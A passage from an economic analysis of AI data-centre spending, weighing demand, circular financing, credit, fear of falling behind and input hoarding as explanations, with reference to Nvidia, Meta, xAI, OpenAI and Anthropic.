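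Some of the money also returns to the company that spent it, as when Nvidia invests in companies that buy its chips. Matsuoka cites estimates of more than $800 billion in such deals, but points out that the total combines very different promises. Oracle's order backlog of $523 billion comes from an audited filing and includes many customers. The $500 billion Stargate programme is an announced ambition. Nvidia's plan to invest $100 billion in OpenAI was a letter of intent, and it stalled in February 2026.

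This explanation can be tested when money gets tighter. If purchases then fall while copies still earn more than they cost, easy credit must have been supporting the purchases. In one small test, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta raised their spending plans by about $80 billion or more after Nvidia's plan stalled. They could because they had mostly been paying from their own earnings. Epoch AI expected capital spending at these four companies and Oracle to exceed their cash from operations only in the third quarter of 2026.

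Cheap loans therefore can't explain much of what the four bought in 2025, though they may well explain purchases by OpenAI's suppliers and smaller cloud firms. A larger test may come if Nvidia withdraws from circular financing deals. IEEE ComSoc's *Will Nvidia's Retreat from Circular Financing Deals Curtail the AI CAPEX Infrastructure* warns that developers and cloud companies may then have to postpone or reduce their purchases.

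Matsuoka estimates that the capacity companies have announced will pay for itself only if token use roughly doubles every year for four years. If developers find ways to move much less data per token, use must grow 2.4-fold a year. If such progress slows, 1.6-fold is enough. He estimates that underlying demand is growing twofold to threefold a year, which leaves little margin. Investors have also become less patient. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day after its October results, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled.

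A company that buys out of fear of falling behind would react more to its rivals' plans than to its own sales. It would also keep ordering when many of its chips were idle, whereas a company that wants digital workers would stop. Meta is the best candidate for buying out of fear. It has no large cloud business to fill its data centres, and its new AI product, Muse, needs so much compute that it isn't yet profitable. Meta expects to make Muse more than ten times as efficient within a year, but in October 2026 it still raised the lower end of its spending plan by $5 billion.

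Meta has also begun to set up a business that rents out computing capacity, and xAI has leased Colossus 1 to Anthropic. Matsuoka thinks this suggests that both companies now expect to need less capacity than they once did. If he is right, they bought more than their own models could use, which is what we would expect from companies that feared falling behind. But xAI's chips did not sit idle, because Anthropic had more customers and was willing to pay a great deal for them. One company can therefore overestimate its own needs while the industry as a whole is short of capacity.

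Companies can have several of these motives at once, and there isn't enough evidence to divide the $730 billion among them. Demand for AI services seems to be the main reason for the large increase in 2026, judging by cloud revenue, rental prices and Anthropic's growth. Anthropic's annualized sales rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter. Epoch AI attributes much of the wider growth in demand to coding and agents, the uses closest to copyable labour.

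### In what sense was the buying aggressive?

The companies bought more than they need for current production. They have signed leases on buildings that don't exist yet, and three of the four largest spenders had negative free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, told analysts that the company expected to "continue investing aggressively". But this is mostly early buying rather than hoarding, since customers were waiting for the capacity when it arrived.

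There is much less evidence that companies bought inputs to keep them from rivals. OpenAI's memory letters come closest, covering up to 40% of the world's DRAM output when OpenAI was using about 11% of the world's AI compute. According to Contrary Research, the deals were for uncut wafers, which leaves open what kind of memory the manufacturers make from them. That would suit a company that wanted to tie up supply, but it would equally suit one that was growing fourfold a year and didn't yet know what memory its chips would need. The letters were also a weak way to keep memory from rivals, because they were non-binding and Samsung and SK Hynix remained free to sell to others.

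The rental market is stronger evidence against a general attempt to deprive competitors of computing power. Google rents chips to both OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete with its own models, and xAI rented its entire first large data centre to a rival. A company that mainly wanted to hold rivals back would have left those chips idle or used them itself. Scarcity seems to have made renting chips to a competitor more profitable than withholding them to weaken it.

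Spending figures can't show whether anyone broke rules to build faster. A company's accounts list a gas turbine or a transformer the same way whether or not the company had permission to run it. Finding out would require comparing when each data centre started operating with when its permits were issued.
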